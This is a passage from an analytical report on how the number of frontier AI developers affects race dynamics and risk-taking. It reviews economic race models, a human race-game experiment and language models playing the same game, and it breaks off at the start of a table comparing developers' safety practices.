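A developer can start a race by releasing something the leaders feel they must answer, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly can in December 2026. It only has to be close enough to overtake a leader that stops to spoil an attempt to slow down. Moonshot, Meta and SpaceX were all within ten points of first place in July, and DeepSeek and Zhipu have both surprised the market with strong open models. About eight developers could therefore start or spoil a race now, and three of them (SpaceX's xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek) were new after ChatGPT. The number depends on how long the leaders stop. A two-month pause might involve only the top three, while a year-long pause would give all eight time to reach the present frontier.

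More developers could reach the frontier within two years. Alibaba, ByteDance, Microsoft and Amazon have the compute. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Discovery Loop have unusually experienced researchers, and Mistral has a major industrial backer. Perhaps half of these eight will fall behind or sell themselves, and one or two companies that few people now watch may take their places, as DeepSeek did. A reasonable guess is that 10 to 15 developers could matter by the end of 2028. The number could be well above that if someone finds a method that needs far less compute. It could fall to two or three if research automation works much better for the leaders than for anyone else.

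## Does each extra competitor make developers take more risk?

An extra competitor probably leads developers to take more risk if it is close to the leaders, and changes little if it is far behind. Most economic models support this, but their results differ for large fields, and in one of them two rivals are more reckless than ten. In experiments, people tend to answer a rival's risky move with a risky move of their own. Nobody has yet run a clean test of whether adding rivals changes how people behave.

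### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, which later work still relies on, of n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

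A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, so when μ is large, the most capable team usually wins and cutting corners gains little. When μ is small, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one.

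How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all face the same decision, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, a difference of es, so the higher chance of winning adds ε × es/μ to its expected payoff. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.

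In a Nash equilibrium, the gain from cutting corners equals the expected loss, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Extra teams lower safety because each team expects to lose less by being careless, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. A team with one rival expects to build the AI itself half the time, but a team with nine rivals expects to do so only a tenth of the time, so its own precautions matter less to it.

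In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong teams, which can be careful because they will probably win anyway. In the third case, every team knows every capability, and the winner's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e.

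The table applies these formulas to a race with e = 0.5 and μ = 4. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

When all capabilities are known, the risk more than doubles as the number of teams rises from two to five, because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them falls from 1.33 to 0.67. The leader cuts safety only when the gap is below 0.5, which happens in 23% of races between two teams and 49% of races among five.

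When each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk. Individual teams do become more reckless, and one with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety of 0.8 against one rival but 0.4 against four. However, a team that weak rarely beats four others, and the most capable of five teams is usually strong enough to be fairly careful. The winner takes some risk in 24% of races between five teams, compared with 14% of races between two, but the average chance of disaster when the winner does take some risk falls from 33% to 17%.

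This benefit does not last as the field grows. With ten teams, even a team with the highest possible capability cuts its safety, and the risk is far higher than with two teams. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge usually helps, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

### Why a distant rival changes nothing

The rule for known capabilities comes from the second-best team's choice. Suppose the leader has a safety of s and is ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as e.

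When e = 1, a leader at 0.9 is 0.3 ahead of a second team at 0.6, so the leader's safety is also 0.3. A newcomer at 0.4 changes nothing, because the second team is still the leader's closest rival. A newcomer at 0.8 shrinks the gap to 0.1, so the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. A newcomer at 1.4 would make the race safer, because it would lead by 0.5 and its safety would be 0.5.

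The July 2026 index scores give a rough idea of what this would mean for real companies, although index points are not the model's units of capability. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point, so on a strict reading the newcomers in third and fourth place, Moonshot and xAI, made no difference.

That reading is probably too strict. A real leader does not know what its rivals will release next month, and a company three points behind could be ahead by then, so the leader has to consider several close rivals, not just the nearest. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the competitive pressure in 2026 would have existed without any new companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI were so close.

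### Rivals who cannot bear to lose

Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong's model to a case where every team promises to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing is then less painful, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what it gives away. If all the teams pledge half the prize, and value the donated half as much as if they had won it themselves, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams and known capabilities, this cuts the risk in the worked example from 27% to 14%, close to the 12% for two teams without a pledge.

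Many of the new developers probably increased enmity, because they were founded partly out of distrust of existing companies or a wish not to depend on foreign ones. A founder who believes the wrong people are about to control AI has a stronger reason to take risks than one who only wants market share.

Shared ownership might reduce enmity a little. Google, Alibaba and Tencent own parts of rival developers, so each would gain something from a rival's success. But developers' founders usually have most of their wealth and reputation tied to one company, and they make the day-to-day decisions about testing and release.

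### Why two rivals might be worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a very different conclusion about the number of developers. In Armstrong's model, the first AI ends the race, and only the winner's precautions matter. Polborn instead assumes that every developer ends up with a product and chooses how tightly to restrict what it can do. Looser restrictions make the product more competitive but more dangerous, and the developer with the loosest restrictions determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone.

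A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore weakens itself without making anyone safer. It relaxes its restrictions to match that rival's, so in equilibrium all the developers are equally reckless, to a degree that depends only on the one that most wants to win.

Suppose that a developer would gain a tenth as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe, that a product twice as strong is twice as likely to win, and that risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Polborn's formula then gives a 2.3% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 1.5% with five and 0.9% with ten. With many rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so a developer gains less by loosening its restrictions. The harm it would suffer in a catastrophe does not shrink in the same way, because dying is just as bad however many others die too.

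Those percentages describe the safest equilibrium. Every developer dropping all restrictions is also an equilibrium, because one careful developer cannot reduce the danger when all the others are reckless.

A single new developer that is keen to win can outweigh the benefit of having more developers. If the two cautious developers are joined by a third that values winning half as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the risk rises from 2.3% to 8.7%, because the first two relax their restrictions to keep up. How much a small advantage improves the chance of winning matters even more. If a slightly better product wins almost every time, two developers can reach a risk of 42% even when they value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

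Polborn's model is more realistic than Armstrong's in one way, since many AI companies sell products at the same time and several of them could cause serious harm. But it assumes that developers lose only competitive strength when they adopt restrictions, while real safety work also takes researchers, chips and time.

### A fixed pool of resources

Polborn has since worked on a model that includes those costs, and in it a larger field is more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

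Dividing the same resources among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A likely reason also appears in Armstrong's simplest case: if a firm's safety work matters mainly when its own AI arrives first, each new rival makes that work less valuable to the firm.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, a firm that reaches AGI benefits on average, even allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Above it, the danger is so great that even the winner loses on average, yet firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that they do so because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win.

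Suppose that building AGI carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to every firm. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the others get 0. Winning is then worth −12 on average (80% of 10, minus 20% of 100), and losing to a rival is worth −20. If nobody builds AGI, every firm gets 0. Each firm would therefore like the race to stop, but if the race continues, it would rather win than lose.

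*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) finds a similar pattern. A disaster that would hit all the racers equally does not change how each of them weighs racing against holding back.

This would help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe, spend billions on building AI and ask governments for rules that would bind everyone. They could be sincere about all three. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the danger stays the same if one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a convincing commitment by one firm to move more slowly and safely should lead its rivals to slow down too. A large developer could therefore reduce the danger by holding back, provided its rivals noticed and believed it.

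Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the field. When there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer, because they can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded field and increase it in a small one. A newcomer could also help in this model if it is a public project that puts safety first.

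Total investment in AI grew after ChatGPT, and Mistral, xAI and the neolabs raised much of their funding from investors who might not otherwise have given it to OpenAI or Google, so the money was not a fixed pool. The supply of skilled people is closer to fixed, since new companies hired many of them from incumbents and the number of researchers who have trained a frontier model grows slowly. Chips are somewhere in between, since manufacturers can make more of them but not quickly. New developers have therefore both enlarged the pool of resources and divided it, and it is hard to say which effect has been larger.

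### What people did in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants online and told each to act for one of two competing companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

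A winner that had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Losers kept their small earnings from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

Even in the most dangerous version of the game, a player could gain by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe in a single round, that player would win by half a step and face a 10% chance of losing everything, but its expected score would rise to about 99 points.

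Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% version after making these predictions.

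A player's choices depended much more on what the rival had just done. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so the result needs to be replicated, but it was strong and appeared in several versions of the analysis.

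The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both sides had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates showed that those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again.

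The experiment supports the idea that rivals copy each other's risks, which is how a race to the bottom would spread. It cannot show the effect of an extra competitor, because every player had exactly one rival. It also did not model a shared catastrophe, since a reckless winner harmed only themselves. People might be more careful if they could harm the other player too, or less careful if someone else would bear part of the harm.

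### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and also ran races with three to five companies. In the first five rounds of the two-player version, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

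For larger races, they report results for two small OpenAI models over 180 races and 6,120 decisions.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models took more risk with four companies than with three, then less with five. The largest change was about 11 percentage points, while the two models were at least 60 points apart whatever the number of companies. The researchers did not run a matching two-player test, so it is unclear whether adding a second rival had a large effect, although GPT-5.4-nano had chosen Unsafe only 54% of the time in the opening rounds of two-player races. Changing the number of companies also changed the payments in each round and the length of the instructions, so the results cannot isolate the effect of an extra rival.

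With no instructions about its personality, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. The true effect of being behind may be larger, because Unsafe moves carry a company forward, which would tend to put the companies that choose them most in the lead. When Pham and colleagues told the model to be more tolerant of risk, the pattern reversed. In the models they tested this way, going from the most cautious personality to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any difference between group sizes.

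It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail on a different model, the small open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, since most are much newer. For now, these games are better evidence of how easily instructions change a model's behaviour than of what companies would do.

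### How well the models fit real newcomers

Armstrong's model assumes every team is equally likely to turn out the strongest, but new AI companies are much less likely to than established ones. Of the eight or so developers that could start or spoil a race in late 2026, three entered the field after ChatGPT. In the model's worked example with known capabilities, going from five teams to eight raises the risk from 27% to 38%. That increase probably overstates the effect of those three, since none of them has kept up with the leaders for long. A developer as far behind as Mistral should have almost no effect on how much risk Anthropic or OpenAI takes.

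Developers that are behind can still be dangerous. Armstrong's model leaves this out by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. A company in tenth place that releases a capable model's weights cannot take them back if someone finds a harmful use for them. Polborn's assumption that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone fits this case better, but it overstates the risk from weak models, which can usually do less harm than strong ones. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, include cases between these two assumptions and find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's.

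Developers know much more about each other now than they did in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was then close to their no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which method would work. ChatGPT and later releases showed which methods worked, and public tests now rank new models within days. In the worked example, this moves the field from the safest column of the table towards the most dangerous one. The capability demonstrations that attracted new developers may therefore also have increased risk by giving everyone better information.

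This conclusion depends on the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is usually safer than private information, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which a small advantage decides the outcome, where rivals who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. Real developers can see each other's released models but keep unreleased ones secret, so they know more than Armstrong's ignorant teams but less than his fully informed ones.

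All these models also assume that a developer gives something up by being safer. This is true of long testing before release, or of having researchers study dangers instead of improving the product. It is less true of training AI models with human feedback, which made them both better behaved and more useful, so competition should encourage that kind of safety work. How far companies have cut the safety work that does require a sacrifice has to be judged from their actual conduct. Whether rivalry makes them build faster or release earlier is a separate question, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) model for two firms.

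The most alarming results occur only when being slightly ahead brings a large reward. Between 2023 and 2026 that reward was usually modest, because a leading model rarely stayed in front for more than a few months and trailing companies could still attract customers and investors. If AI systems that do research made an early lead permanent, coming second would be much worse, and each additional developer close to the front would give the others a much stronger reason to cut safety than any entrant has so far.

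## Does a larger field move faster?

A new developer near the front probably makes the others move faster, at least while there are only a few of them, but one far behind probably makes little difference. The evidence comes almost entirely from economic models, and in most of them the number of developers matters less than how much a head start is worth and whether rivals can see each other slow down.

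### The value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI gradually takes over AI research. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

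Each month of this period has some hazard, meaning a rate at which a catastrophe might occur. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month totals 12% over a year, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of every developer.

Slowing down reduces the total hazard because safety researchers learn more about making each new level of capability safe before it arrives. But it also adds hazard, because developers spend longer at each level, exposed to whatever danger remains. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. If developers put half their compute into capability research, a month's extra safety knowledge removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6, so the value of a month is about 8.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures). The value is much lower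 for developers that are already moving slowly, because they have less hazard left to remove.

Each developer compares the value of a month with what it would lose by finishing a month later. Gan expresses that loss as a hurdle, the smallest value of a month for which a developer will accept the delay:

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of developers | 3 |
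| r | discount rate, or how much less a developer values income that comes a month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ | how strongly a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize | 0.075 per month |
| Π | size of the prize, which only one developer wins | 3 times B |
| B | what each developer is worth without the prize | 1 |

To derive the formula, suppose all N developers are level and one speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. It gains r because its income comes sooner. It also improves its odds against each rival by a factor of e^κ, or about 1.08 (a year's lead would improve them by a factor of 2.5). Its chance of winning the prize was 1/N, and the month's lead raises that by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this increase by the prize, Π, and dividing by the developer's expected value before the speed-up, B + Π/N, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)].

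Speeding up adds hazard. If V is the value of a month, one developer speeding up adds only V/N to the industry's hazard, because the other N − 1 have not changed their speed. The added hazard threatens all of them, but the developer counts only the threat to itself. Gan calls the threat to the others, which it ignores, the hazard externality. Setting V/N equal to the two gains and multiplying by N gives the hurdle.

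With three developers, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 3/(3 + 3) = 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. Developers keep speeding up while the value of a month is below the hurdle. That value rises as they speed up, so they stop speeding up when it reaches the hurdle.

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
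|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One speed chosen for all, to maximise their joint value | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a third developer shortens the period by almost ten months, and adding a fourth shortens it by a little over three more. A fifth changes nothing, because all the developers are already doing as much capability research as they can. Even halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end only from 18 months to about 22, because compute keeps growing and a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages.

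These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk or speed. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that three rivals would put half their compute into research, and chose κ to produce that share. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and only the differences between it and the other rows are results.

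Those changes depend heavily on κ. If a head start is half as useful, three developers spend only 8% of their compute on capability research and take 29.4 months. Halving the usefulness of a head start slows the race slightly more than removing one of the three developers from the main scenario.

The assumed danger matters too. Gan notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%. If full-speed development carried a risk that low, three developers would spend more than half their compute on capability research even with no prize, because each month of delay would reduce the danger so little.

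### When each developer adds its own danger

The main scenario assumes that a new developer raises the industry's total hazard only if someone speeds up. Under that assumption, three developers create the same total hazard as two moving at the same pace, and each accounts for a smaller share of it. It seems more realistic that a company that trains its own powerful model adds to the total even if no one speeds up.

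Gan also works out this case, keeping each developer's hazard fixed at what it was with three developers. A developer then counts the same share of its own danger however many rivals it has. The part of the hurdle that comes from the prize is 6.75% for two developers, peaks at 7.5% for three, and falls to 7.2% for four and 6.75% for five. In a crowded field a developer is unlikely to win, so a month's lead adds less to its chances.

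Each developer may therefore slow down slightly as the field grows beyond three. But total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Five developers have the same hurdle as two, so they move at the same pace, but together they create two and a half times as much hazard.

In both versions, every new developer has as much compute as the existing ones, which few real entrants do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divided a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and still found that AGI arrived sooner. Both approaches indicate that going from two serious competitors to three speeds up development, but they give much less reason to think that going from ten to eleven does.

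### If every discovery were public

If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. A developer that spent more on research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so it would have no better chance of winning the prize. Its research would also increase the shared danger in the same proportion as it sped everyone up. Gan shows that the hurdle then falls to r, or 0.25% a month, and the developers slow to the pace in the last row of the table without enforcement.

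Real releases of open weights are far from this. They do not reveal all the data, methods and failed experiments behind a model. They also come late, because a developer can use the model privately before it releases the weights. Gan points out that such a delay, and any research that a developer keeps to itself, bring back part of the contest.

A short delay can weaken the contest without ending it. With Gan's value of κ, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. With a four-month lead, roughly the average gap Epoch AI found between the best closed and open models, the chance is 40%.

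A bigger problem is that the result holds only if everyone publishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, so they can learn from what others publish while keeping their own discoveries secret. Gan's calculation also covers only developers within one country, but foreign rivals could read the published findings without publishing their own.

Partial openness might even speed up the race. Releases like Llama and R1 raise N in Gan's formula if they bring more developers close to the front. But they also shorten leads, which makes being first less valuable. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

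### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

A developer can also move faster by releasing a finished model sooner. Choi and colleagues study this decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its product at once, or test it privately during the first period and then decide whether to release it. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is unsafe. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

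For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that both products are unsafe and an 80% chance that both are safe. Safe products earn 100 in each period, which the firms share if both are selling. Unsafe products earn nothing and cost 450 in liability, also shared. Private testing always reveals whether the products are safe. An early release then loses 10 on average in the first period (80% of 100, minus 20% of 450), so the firms' combined profit is highest if both wait. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market the first firm to release would keep.

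| Share the first firm keeps | Each firm's expected profit if both wait | If both release early | If it alone releases early | If it alone waits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 35 | 34 | 36 | both wait |
| 60% | 40 | 35 | 38 | 32 | either both wait or both release early |
| 65% | 40 | 35 | 42 | 28 | both release early |

When the first firm keeps 65%, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both end up with 35 instead of the 40 they would get if both waited. When it keeps 60%, a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too, but a firm that expects its rival to release early will do the same, because waiting would leave it with 32. Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases in this second case to the fear of missing out. A rumour that a rival is about to launch could be enough to trigger them.

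Early release also becomes more likely when the products are similar. If the two risks in the example were independent, a firm that kept 65% of the market would no longer gain enough from early release to choose it whatever its rival did. Its head start is valuable only if the rival's product is also safe, which is more likely when both use the same methods. Newcomers that distil a leader's model or build on its open weights increase this similarity.

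Competition can also make firms too slow. When private testing is unreliable and the products are similar, a rival's launch is the best available test of a firm's own product, and the firm can learn from it without releasing anything. Each firm then prefers the other to go first. Choi and colleagues find cases in which neither releases early, or only one does, although both would earn more if both did. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, firms tend to go from releasing too early to waiting too long, until eventually waiting is right for everyone. If an unsafe product costs a firm as much as a safe one earns, that happens when the chance is about 73%.

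Before ChatGPT, Google and DeepMind may have held back their own chatbots to see how the public would react to someone else's, or they may have underestimated demand, as OpenAI did. Once ChatGPT succeeded, they had much less to learn by waiting.

The model has only two firms, so it cannot show what adding a third would do. It also assumes a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. That is roughly true of a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but not of open weights.

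### Slowing down without an agreement

Developers in Gan's model choose a speed once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms change speed at any time, and they sometimes hold back without any agreement.

In the model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the two firms can. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms are pacing if both advance only as fast as safety research does, and racing if both go as fast as they can.

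Three quantities determine which they do. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose g is one half, α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year, and going beyond the safe level brings a constant hazard.

When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% a year. If the hazard is below 5% a year, both firms would rather race, and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α, or 10% a year. If the hazard is above 10% a year, a leading firm does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race forever.

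Between 5% and 10%, either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Pacing can last if each firm knows that speeding up would make its rival race from then on. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 2% and 4%.

Statements by the heads of the leading companies fit this middle range. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

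Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared danger does not slow a race. In Tan's model, each competitor assumes that a rival will deploy if it does not, so waiting protects nobody, and the loser gets almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can lower the danger by slowing down, because its rival is behind and may also slow down after catching up. Their model seems closer to the industry of 2026, in which a trailing developer can still earn money. Tan's would fit better if the first company to automate AI research could shut everyone else out.

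This kind of restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival knows nothing about the model. A firm can use that time to race in secret and build a lead that its rival's later response cannot undo. In the middle range of hazard, pacing continues only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15% a year, the delay can be up to about two years if the hazard is 6%, but only about five months if the hazard is 5.2%. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months, which would be too long at the lower hazard.

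Firms can sustain pacing despite secrecy, however long the delay, if the hazard is high enough (above 10% a year in the example), because speeding up would not be worth the risk even if nobody noticed. Where secrecy does matter, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as the AI testing research organisation METR, follow their unreleased work.

*Racing to Ruin* offers a hint about larger fields, using a model in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, and all know that the others are rational, none continues past the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the profit from developing after its rivals have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument works for any number of firms. The last firm still developing would choose to stop at that point, so the second-last can safely stop before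 it does, and so on back to the first.

It is harder to trust a large group of rivals than a single one. With two firms, racing until disaster becomes the only equilibrium if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that each rival will eventually stop, and its doubts about them are independent. If it has seven rivals, it is only 70% sure that all of them will stop. Better monitoring helps, but not always, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

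### Do distant followers give up?

Economists studied races between companies long before they studied AI. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a second competitor would make any difference. In their simplest model, two firms seek the same discovery, and each firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both firms'.

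A tiny head start then decides the race. If both firms keep going, the earlier starter will be first to reach the point where it can expect a profit even with a competitor. It will not quit after that, so the later firm would have to. The later firm foresees this and drops out immediately, even though with luck it might have made the discovery first. The leader continues alone, with no pressure to hurry.

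This changes if a follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Research may have several stages, so a firm that is behind can leap ahead by finishing one first. Or firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. In either case, firms that are close together compete hard, and those that fall too far behind drop out.

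In later models, the pace also depends on the gap between the leader and the follower. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise found that both firms speed up if the follower draws level.

Real followers do not always give up, however. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the example of Celera Genomics, which set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. Celera started well behind. The public project responded by moving its target date up from 2005 to 2003 and working much faster, but Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000.

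Doraszelski explains such cases by assuming that past research keeps improving a firm's chances. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can then ease off, while the follower eventually works harder than the leader to catch up. In this model, total effort is not always greatest when the firms are level.

Some newcomers have behaved as the older theory predicts. Baichuan, 01.AI and Aleph Alpha dropped out of the contest to build large general-purpose models, and many neolabs never entered it. Mistral has stayed in, but it is too far behind to give Anthropic much reason to hurry.

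AI also has both features that keep followers in a race. A new method can let a trailing company jump forward, as reasoning models did for DeepSeek, and developers hide much of their progress. Distillation also makes catching up cheaper. In July 2026 Moonshot was close enough to put pressure on the leader, although it had looked far behind a few months earlier. Rivals may worry more about Safe Superintelligence than about Mistral, because they cannot tell how far behind Safe Superintelligence is.

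## Have safety practices weakened as the field grew?

Most newcomers have weaker safety practices than the incumbents, so average practice has probably worsened as the field has grown. The incumbents have also weakened some of their promises, especially promises to stop if they cannot make a model safe. Their everyday precautions have held up better, and a few have become stronger. Competition partly explains why the incumbents weakened their promises, but they were probably more worried about one another than about newcomers.

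### How newcomers compare with incumbents

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a score below 0.7 is a fail.

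The table also includes two public promises. The first came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where many companies pledged to publish a safety framework, a policy covering the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The second is the EU code of practice, a set of guidelines for complying with the EU's AI Act.

| Developer | Founded after ChatGPT | Overall score | Published framework | Seoul commitments | EU code | Grade for testing |
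|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
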